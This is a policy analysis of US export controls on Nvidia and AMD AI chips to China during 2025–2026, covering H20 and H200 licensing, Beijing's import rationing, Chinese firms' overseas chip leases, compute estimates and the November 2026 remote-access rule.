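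Sales can keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips only if Beijing allows it. China adopted a national policy of building its own chip industry in 2014, long before the AI chip controls, and in August 2025 it turned down the H20, which its firms had rushed to buy a few months earlier. Brookings blames the April halt in sales, which it says taught Chinese authorities that Washington would keep changing the rules and that any firm building on American chips could lose its supply. If Brookings is right, uninterrupted sales might have preserved the dependence, but resuming sales in July was too late.

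Opponents of the sales emphasize the H20's strength in inference. Before the April halt, IFP called on BIS to block the chip, arguing that inference had become central to developing models as well as serving them. Developers now improve a model partly by using inference to generate many attempts at a problem and then rewarding the good ones. The million H20s sold in 2024 were equivalent to only 150,000 H100s by TPP, the official measure, but to 1.2 million in memory bandwidth, so they gave China far more capacity for decode than TPP suggested.

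Whether an H20 adds to China's compute or merely replaces a Huawei chip depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make. IFP's December 2025 analysis estimates China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025. It argues that Huawei can sell everything it makes, partly because the state requires some buyers to use domestic chips, so American sales would add to Chinese production. This also weakens the argument that H20 sales keep China dependent on American chips, since Huawei would not lose many sales to Nvidia. Tencent's shortage of chips for its cloud customers in late 2025 supports IFP's analysis, because Tencent could have bought more domestic chips if they had been plentiful.

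A comparison with Huawei's Ascend 910C gives some support to Trump's description of the H20 as "obsolete". By IFP's figures, the 910C has about five times the H20's arithmetic speed and 80 percent of its memory bandwidth. By late 2025, a Chinese firm that could get a 910C and make its software work had less reason to want an H20. But there were too few chips available, and the refusal reduced the supply further. If Nvidia had kept selling H20s at the 2024 rate, about half a million would have reached China in the six months after the August licenses, instead of about 5,000.

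## The H200: licensed in Washington, limited by Beijing

After Beijing turned down the H20 in 2025, a US license no longer guaranteed a sale in China. When Washington began licensing the H200, a far more powerful chip, Nvidia needed a BIS license to export the chips for every purchase, and the Chinese buyer needed its own government's approval to import them. Through most of 2026, Beijing allowed far fewer H200s than Washington did.

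President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the H200 and similar chips could go to approved customers in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H20 was a version weakened for China, but the H200 was the same chip Nvidia had been selling to American customers since 2024.

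### What the January rule required

The rule implementing this decision took effect on January 15, 2026. It names the H200 and AMD's competing chip, the MI325X, and sets ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The MI325X comes much closer to these ceilings than the H200 does, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second by AMD's published specifications. BIS therefore seems to have set the limits to admit AMD's chip and keep out Nvidia's next generation, since the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

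Nvidia had designed the A800 and the H20 to fit earlier limits. It could not design a new chip for these limits, because a chip qualified only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

Even a qualifying chip was not certain to get a license. The case-by-case review was open only to exporters that met further conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security listed in the rule:

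- Exports of a chip to China could total no more than half of what US customers had received since the chip went on sale. The regulation counts this in TPP, but for a single model the result is the same as counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China.
- Sales to China could not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
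- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States had to test chips from every shipment there, to confirm that they were no more powerful than the application stated.
- The buyer had to explain how it would keep out military users and companies on the Entity List, including any that might try to use the chips over a network.

The screening condition mattered to Alibaba and Tencent because both rent computing power to other companies. The exporter had to give BIS a list of the Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely, so a developer such as Moonshot could rent licensed H200s only if it was on that list. Zhipu could not use them because it is on the Entity List. Cloud providers and their customers also had to agree not to transfer the weights (the parameters of a finished model) to anyone the license did not name, unless BIS consented. Many Chinese developers publish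 their models' weights. Read literally, this condition would require a cloud customer to get BIS's consent before publishing a model trained on the chips.

The 25 percent charge on these sales is an import tariff and is not in the BIS rule. The case-by-case policy covered only exports from the United States, but the contract chipmaker TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. This let the government collect the tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. An import tariff also avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had made the 15 percent arrangement for the H20 legally doubtful.

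### What Washington approved

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, but on November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips from December 2025 through May 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3,444,160 chips to China, and by May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26 percent, under 21 licenses.

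| Buyer | Nvidia and AMD chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others (by subtraction) | about 458,000 | 52% |

Alibaba did worse than most. It reportedly sought 950,000 chips, so BIS approved only about 8 percent of its request.

Press reports gave different sizes for these licenses. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the allowance was up to 100,000 chips per company. The figure of 150,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent is higher because it includes 75,000 AMD chips as well as 75,000 Nvidia chips. The BIS records are the better source for what BIS had approved by May, although it may have approved more chips later. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared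 ten Chinese companies, which is consistent with 21 licenses if some companies received separate licenses for Nvidia and AMD chips.

The release set off a dispute about how carefully BIS had checked the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, together account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). However, the Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not in itself block exports, and some of the companies were added to it only after BIS had approved their licenses.

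The evidence about less familiar companies is more troubling. A New York Times investigation, summarized by Times of AI (*NYT*, 2026), found that BIS had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers, although its office was empty and it had ties to a blacklisted firm. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House committee, described New Matrix and another company, Maginfra, as suspected "smuggling fronts". Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in all their applications, according to the committee. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

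Nvidia replied that the process had taken more than half a year and that the licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. That ratio is weak evidence of careful checking, because exporters may have asked for more than they expected to get. A low approval rate also would not excuse approving a company with an empty office.

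### How Beijing rationed imports

None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). More Chinese companies were still receiving US permission at the time (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), so a lack of US licenses was not the main obstacle.

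Beijing began to relent that month. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could receive permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

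Beijing reserved the H200 for training and left inference to Chinese chips, whose software and networking were less suited to large training runs. The H200's fast memory also makes it excellent at inference, so companies would have had good reason to use it for both. The restriction kept the large and growing inference market open to domestic suppliers.

The government then approved imports case by case. By August 21, ByteDance and Tencent had received the first deliveries, about 10,000 chips each, or 13 percent of the Nvidia chips Washington had licensed for each company. In early November, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months.

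A cluster of 10,000 H200s is useful but small by 2026 standards. It could train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier in about 18 days if it sustained 40 percent of its peak speed. Leading developers outside China were using clusters many times larger.

### The chips in Hong Kong

James wrote in August that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, which appears to conflict with James's account.

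They can be reconciled if Beijing imposed the restriction. The January rule eased exports to China itself, not to Chinese companies' sites abroad, so BIS would have had little reason to license chips for China and then keep them out of the mainland. Beijing, however, had not approved large imports. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, but mainland China controls its own imports separately. A chip could therefore reach Hong Kong under a US license and wait there for Beijing's permission. If so, a chip that "must stay outside" and one "awaiting shipment" were both waiting for that permission.

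The figure of 600,000 is harder to accept. It would be more than two-thirds of all the chips that BIS had approved by May, including AMD's, and almost all 600,000 would have had to arrive after Kessler's statement in mid-July. Nvidia also booked only $2.4 billion from licensed chips in the quarter to October 25, which would be $4,000 per chip if it had sold 600,000.

Actual prices were many times higher. A Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan (roughly $65,000) per H200 in October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. Most of the 600,000 chips could have been stock that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold, or the two sources may have overestimated the number.

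The stock in Hong Kong, whatever its size, did not relieve the shortage on the mainland. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Small numbers of chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

### Nvidia's sales and the halt

Nvidia has not disclosed how many chips it sold for the $2.4 billion. At the university's price, the total would be about 37,000, but that price probably includes a reseller's markup, so the number was likely higher. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000. Either total is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each.

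The licensed chips brought in only about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The US tariff on them would have been about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price.

The sales stopped almost as soon as they began. Colette Kress announced the halt on November 17 without giving a reason. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that Beijing's refusal to authorize imports had limited sales. If 600,000 chips, or even a fraction of that number, were already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

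Political pressure in Washington may also have contributed. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, amid questions about chip smuggling. On the day Kress spoke, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Harvey Jones, the company's first chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

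As of early December, Chinese companies could still receive H200s that Nvidia had shipped before the halt, if Beijing let them in.

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had already ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the US rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in the quarter.

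### From request to delivery

The table measures each stage in H100-equivalents, counting an H200 as one and an MI325X as about 1.32. Because the number of each chip is unclear, the first two rows give a range. The low end assumes all the chips are H200s, and the high end assumes all are MI325Xs. The later rows cover only Nvidia's chips.

| Stage | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of chips requested |
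|---|---|---|---|
| Requested from BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160 | 3.4 to 4.6 million | 100% |
| Approved by BIS by May 11 | 879,868 | 0.88 to 1.16 million | 26% |
| Possible total of Beijing's approvals, reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 | Less than 200,000 | Less than 6% |
| Sold by Nvidia in the quarter to October 25 (estimate) | 37,000 to 80,000 | 37,000 to 80,000 | 1% to 2% |
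| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 | About 20,000 | 0.6% |

Washington approved about a quarter of the chips requested, and Nvidia sold less than a tenth of those. Beijing's limits therefore account for most of the difference between the number of chips BIS licensed and the number Chinese companies received.

The approved chips would have greatly increased China's computing power. Based on the earlier calculation of growth in training compute, a leading three-month training run in late 2026 would need about 973,000 H100-equivalents. All the chips approved by BIS, working together, would roughly have met that need, while one company's 10,000 H200s would meet about 1 percent of it. Even 200,000 H200s would have added substantially to Chinese supply, since Chinese factories were expected to make fewer than half a million comparable chips that year.

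### Why both governments hesitated

The Trump administration presented the sales as a way to spread American technology. Kessler said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang made the commercial case in April, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The tariff also gave the government a financial interest in the sales.

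The January rule capped exports to China at half of American sales so that China could not overtake the United States in the number of H200s. It put American orders first because factories could not make enough advanced chips for everyone, and it banned military users to keep the chips from directly aiding China's military. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that expert witnesses at a House hearing the day after BIS announced the rule doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could greatly advance its military ambitions.

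Beijing wanted the chips because Chinese companies were short of compute and domestic alternatives could not yet match them for training. But it feared depending on chips that Washington could cut off, as happened with the H20 in April 2025. Large imports would also have taken customers from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

Beijing's handling of the trade got it much of what it wanted while limiting that dependence. Its companies could use H200s where Chinese chips were weakest but still had to buy Chinese chips for most other work. This undercut the American case for the sales. If the purpose was to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and deny Huawei revenue, a few tens of thousands of chips reserved for training would do little toward either. But so few chips also could not have transformed China's military or its AI industry, as Mast feared unrestricted sales would.

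### What Congress tried to do

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 19, 2025, 11 days after Trump's announcement. The bill would treat exports of AI chips to adversaries somewhat like arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress of planned sales of any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Lawmakers would then have 30 days to review a sale and could try to block it. Tom's Hardware notes that an earlier bill, the SAFE Chips Act, aimed to curb the same exports in a different way.

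Few Republicans criticized the president's decision publicly, but Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) found that more were uneasy about it privately. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. He endorsed a claim on X that the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, according to ArcaMax. The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless advanced it on January 21 by a vote of 42 to 2, with one member voting present, Roll Call (2026) reported.

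BIS still approved hundreds of thousands of chips after the vote. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026) quotes Mast as saying in February that he wanted "no Chinese military end-users". His committee also advanced the Chip Security Act, which would strengthen safeguards against the diversion of exported chips.

Congress had more success obtaining information. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give license records to the chair or the senior minority member of the responsible committees when they ask. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had used this power to demand records on the chip sales, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks. The law also allows a committee to publish such records if it decides that keeping them secret would harm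 the national interest. Mast's committee voted to publish them on November 19, two days after Nvidia announced the halt. By then Huang and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee.

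## Renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad

While few H200s reached mainland China, Chinese firms were already using more powerful Nvidia chips in other countries. The B200, for instance, was too powerful to qualify for export to China under the January 2026 rule, but a Chinese firm could rent thousands of them in Malaysia or Norway. Until November 2026, neither the firm nor the company renting out the chips usually needed a US license.

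Chinese firms rented chips abroad mainly because they could not get enough at home. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts Chinese demand for AI chips in 2026 at more than 5 million and domestic supply at 3.5 million. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) reports that Chinese tenants came to dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia.

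### How a lease works

One of the largest known leases is between ByteDance and Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes about 36,000 B200 chips in 500 racks, costing more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had previously operated only about $100 million of hardware.

Such a lease typically works as follows:

1. The Chinese firm agrees to rent a certain number of chips for several years. It often signs through a subsidiary in Singapore.
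2. The cloud company borrows money against that contract and buys the servers. Before November 2026 it needed no US license to do so, because it was not Chinese and the chips were going to a country such as Malaysia.
3. A data center operator installs the servers in a building with enough power and cooling. The cloud company may own the building or rent space in it.
4. The Chinese firm copies its training data to the site, and its engineers run the training over a network from China.
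5. The firm downloads the finished model and runs it for users on chips in China.

In an arrangement Chinese engineers call 外训内推, roughly "train abroad, infer at home", firms reserve the chips they rent abroad for training and run inference on the H20s and Chinese chips they have at home. Data center professionals told the business magazine Caijing that many AI companies had settled on this as a compromise (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, August 2026).

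ByteDance is a partial exception. TikTok's users are outside China, so ByteDance can use chips abroad to serve them as well as to train models.

### Who pays and who bears the risk

| Party | What it pays for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tenant | Rent over several years | Losing access, perhaps in the middle of a training run |
| Cloud company | Chips and servers | The tenant stops paying before the loan is repaid |
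| Data center operator | Building, power connection and cooling | An empty building |
| Lender | Most of the cost at the start | Chips worth less than the remaining debt |

The terms of the Malaysian deal are not public, but a hypothetical loan can illustrate the sums involved. If Aolani borrowed the full $2.5 billion at 10 percent interest and repaid it in equal installments over a four-year lease, it would pay about $790 million a year, or $2.50 for every hour that each chip was available. Electricity might add about 20 cents per chip-hour, and Aolani would also need to cover the building and staff and make a profit. If ByteDance left after two years, Aolani would still owe nearly $1.4 billion and would have to find a new customer for 36,000 aging chips.

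A bank would hesitate to lend that much to a company of Aolani's size based on its earnings alone, but a long contract with ByteDance makes the loan less risky. ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington allowed the sales, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by TechRepublic, so it could afford the rent. The bank could also expect to resell the chips if the deal failed, as long as they remained scarce.

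Large American cloud companies depend less on this kind of borrowing. Garcia Herrero reports that they pay for new data centers from cash flow, bonds and private credit, and that self-built centers made up 48 percent of live US capacity in June 2026. In Southeast Asia, smaller companies often build for a tenant, and their ability to repay their loans depends on the lease.

Some cloud companies have relied heavily on a single Chinese customer. Nscale, a British cloud company, earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue from Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document named Spring only as a significant customer. Morales adds that the deal helped Nscale win contracts worth billions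 of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft.

By the end of September 2026, US banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had put almost $7.5 billion into China-linked data center builders, suppliers and operators in Southeast Asia. The figure comes from a New York Times analysis reported in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026).

When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access in November 2026, it put leases and loans at risk even where the tenant had good credit and was willing to pay.

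### Why firms could rent chips they could not buy

The license requirement for Chinese companies' own sites abroad, in force since 2023, also covers their foreign subsidiaries. Spring therefore could not buy B200s for a data center in Norway without a license, even though it is a Singapore company. But it could rent them there from Nscale, because BIS did not count selling computing capacity as a shipment.

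The rules also barely covered who owned the building. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A Chinese operator could provide the halls, power and cooling while a non-Chinese company owned the chips. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms could access high-end Nvidia chips in the region either by buying computing power or by installing their own server cabinets. Installing cabinets was legally riskier because a Chinese firm would have needed a license for any controlled chips it owned in them.

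Caijing lists three ways in which a Chinese firm could still break US law:

- renting controlled chips without a license while on the Entity List or a US sanctions list
- using a shell company or false documents to hide from the landlord who controlled the tenant
- moving the chips from the foreign data center to China, as US officials suspected in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company

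The first of these is less clear than the other two, because BIS's advice that computing capacity is not a shipment contained no obvious exception for listed companies. In May 2025, BIS warned that a cloud company might need a license if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial chatbots.

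By the same reasoning, Chinese firms were allowed to rent chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks this was probably happening, but that Chinese firms preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

Washington had several chances to restrict these rentals earlier. The Carnegie Endowment points out that BIS could have used conditions on its export licenses to limit what foreign data centers did with US chips, and suggests that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. For Southeast Asia, however, BIS would first have had to require licenses, which it did not do for Malaysia and its neighbors until November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made it a violation to lease restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers, according to TechSpot, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May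 2025.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would count remote access as an export. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and Caijing reported in August that it was before the Senate. According to the Carnegie Endowment, if the bill became law and BIS wrote rules under it, cloud companies would have to check who their customers and end users were, and BIS could penalize the companies wherever they were based.

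### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia. They leased chips from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, and demand rose after Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. TechSpot reports that a Singapore data center executive called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware while complying with US rules. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that the two companies seemed to have relied primarily on such leased chips for their most advanced models.

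Accounts differ on which chips the Chinese firms used. TechSpot describes hardware from the H100 and A100 families, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20. The H100 is more plausible for training, since a data center operator in Malaysia could buy it freely and it does the arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20. But Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s outside China in mid-2025, and some of those may have served Chinese customers.

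By 2026, Chinese firms were signing larger leases for newer chips. China Money Network reported that Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba sought similar deals. Tencent is also due to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The $3 billion figure in the title suggests that Nscale's business with Chinese customers had grown well beyond the site in Norway.

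The table counts each chip in these deals as 2.3 H100-equivalents, the ratio for the B200. This is probably too low for newer chips such as the GB300.

| Tenant | Landlord and place | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | 100,000 | 230,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 | 83,000 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | More than 2,000 | About 5,000 |

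The Malaysian lease alone would give ByteDance about eight times as much computing power as the roughly 10,000 H200s it had received by August 2026. DeepSeek had its own stock of Nvidia chips, and the Financial Times described it in 2025 as an exception that trained its models in China.

### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

Moonshot, which had no early stockpile of chips, became the center of the political dispute over renting. It released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and later published the weights. Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model.

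On July 22 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained its model on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand. Caijing reports that he called this an attempt to get around the export controls. He also accused the company of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's best model, which means training its own model on that model's answers.

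Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied the next day that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and international cooperation, and that China opposed turning technology and trade into political issues. In the remarks Caijing quotes, he neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand.

Later reporting makes the central claim more believable. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to compute abroad, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of American and British press reports. Moonshot would be unlikely to expect such a delay unless it trained largely on foreign chips. The reporting does not confirm where the chips are or what type they are.

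Even if Kratsios was right about Thailand, Moonshot had not necessarily broken the law. Renting GB300s from a non-Chinese owner was generally legal in July 2026, provided Moonshot had not concealed its identity. By August 7, after the accusation, BIS was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Caijing reported that the agency's enforcement staff had until then concentrated on chip smuggling.

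### How much compute Chinese firms rented

The construction boom is easiest to see in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Contracted data center capacity there grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to figures from the research firm Structure Research reported by Caijing. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 2.3 gigawatts could power about 1.5 million H100s. That is an upper limit on what Johor could offer Chinese AI firms, because some of the capacity is for American companies or ordinary servers, and customers may sign contracts long before the buildings are ready.

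According to Faisal, the New York Times found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This count does not measure how many chips Chinese firms rented, because a center with one small Chinese customer counts the same as one used entirely by ByteDance.

In October 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to estimate the total computing power available to Chinese firms. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) explains that IFP added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms could access through foreign cloud companies. IFP measured all of these in H100-equivalents and projected the total a year ahead.

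| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All Chinese AI compute | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Remote share (calculated) | 22% | 32% |

One estimate puts the remote share for 2026 at about 24 percent, which would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Either figure is more than ten times the number of H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold under license by late October.

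IFP forecast that China would add 4.2 million H100-equivalents during 2027, including 1.8 million (43 percent) through remote access. The forecast assumed that earlier trends would continue, so the November rule has already made it out of date, but it still shows how much computing power Chinese firms stood to lose.

Other estimates are very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. To get the upper bound, it subtracts the compute that American AI labs rent and estimates how much of the remainder Chinese firms could be using. According to the analysis, the lower bound is much more likely if press reports are accurate. It also cites ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million, which came from a Monte Carlo simulation that recalculated the total many times with different plausible values for the unknown quantities.

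IFP and ChinaTalk therefore agree, but probably relied on many of the same reports of individual deals. Contracts are private and tenants sign through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, so both could have missed the same leases. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government should require cloud companies to identify their customers, even if it does not intend to stop the rentals.

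The known deals suggest that IFP's estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents is reasonable and perhaps low. The four leases in the table total about 330,000. SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle in Southeast Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-class chips by the summer of 2026, which would add at least 575,000 H100-equivalents. Fewer than 100,000 of the 1 million would then be left for Alibaba, Moonshot and everyone else. Either the true total is higher than IFP's estimate, or some of this capacity was not yet running.

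A million H100-equivalents spread across several countries cannot work as one machine. Each developer can train only on the chips in the clusters it rents, so the size of its largest cluster matters more to it than the national total.

### Moving the data

A firm that trains a model abroad has to get its data there first. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases, the Wall Street Journal reported. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home.

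Flying the data was sensible because sending 80 terabytes over a connection that sustains 100 megabits per second would take 74 days. At 1 gigabit per second it would take about a week, but a firm may struggle to sustain that speed across China's border. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier training example take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, and video takes up far more.

Bringing a trained model back to China is easier than sending the training data abroad, because the model is much smaller. At 8 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model would take under ten minutes to transfer over a 1-gigabit connection, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about six hours. Before November 2026, US controls did not stop these transfers. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that the controls restricted shipments of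 chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

Chinese law limits the data that firms can send abroad for training. Under rules that China's internet regulator issued in March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data" or the personal information of more than a million people in a year. The rules are a minor obstacle to using public web pages, which a firm can collect outside China. They matter more for users' conversations with a chatbot, which developers use to improve a model after its main training run. A firm can avoid exporting these conversations by doing the main run abroad and the later refinement, which needs fewer chips, in China.

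The distance to a data center abroad causes little trouble. During training, most data moves between chips in the same building, and engineers in Beijing only need to send commands and read results. Inference is also delayed only modestly. Light takes about 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Singapore and back through fiber, at 4,500 kilometers each way, and a user waits for that once per answer, not once per token. Crowded connections at the border would add more delay. Rules on personal data and the availability of adequate chips at home are probably stronger reasons to keep inference in China.

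### Depending on a landlord

Tenants also have to trust the company that runs the machines. Its staff have physical access to the servers that hold the training data and the unfinished model, and tenants depend on them to replace faulty parts quickly. A single failed chip can stall a large training run, leaving the tenant paying rent on thousands of idle chips until it is repaired.

Firms that rent chips can also lose access to them more easily than firms that own them. A firm that bought 10,000 H800s in 2023 can keep running them in Beijing whatever the US government decides. But Aolani, which rents 36,000 B200s to ByteDance in Malaysia, must obtain a US license by February 17, 2027, to continue doing so.

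## The November 2026 rule on remote access and what it stopped

On November 16, 2026, BIS released the rule that put Aolani's lease to ByteDance in doubt. The rule took effect three days later, but because it is an interim final rule, the public can still comment on it until January 19, 2027.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to release it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

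The arrangement followed a dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

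### What needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity is not an export. The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. It controls the chips rather than the rental service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to firms headquartered in China. This applies to data centers in any foreign country, whoever owns them.

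A tenant counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The rule therefore covers Spring, the Singapore subsidiary through which ByteDance rented chips in Norway. It also covers tenants from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

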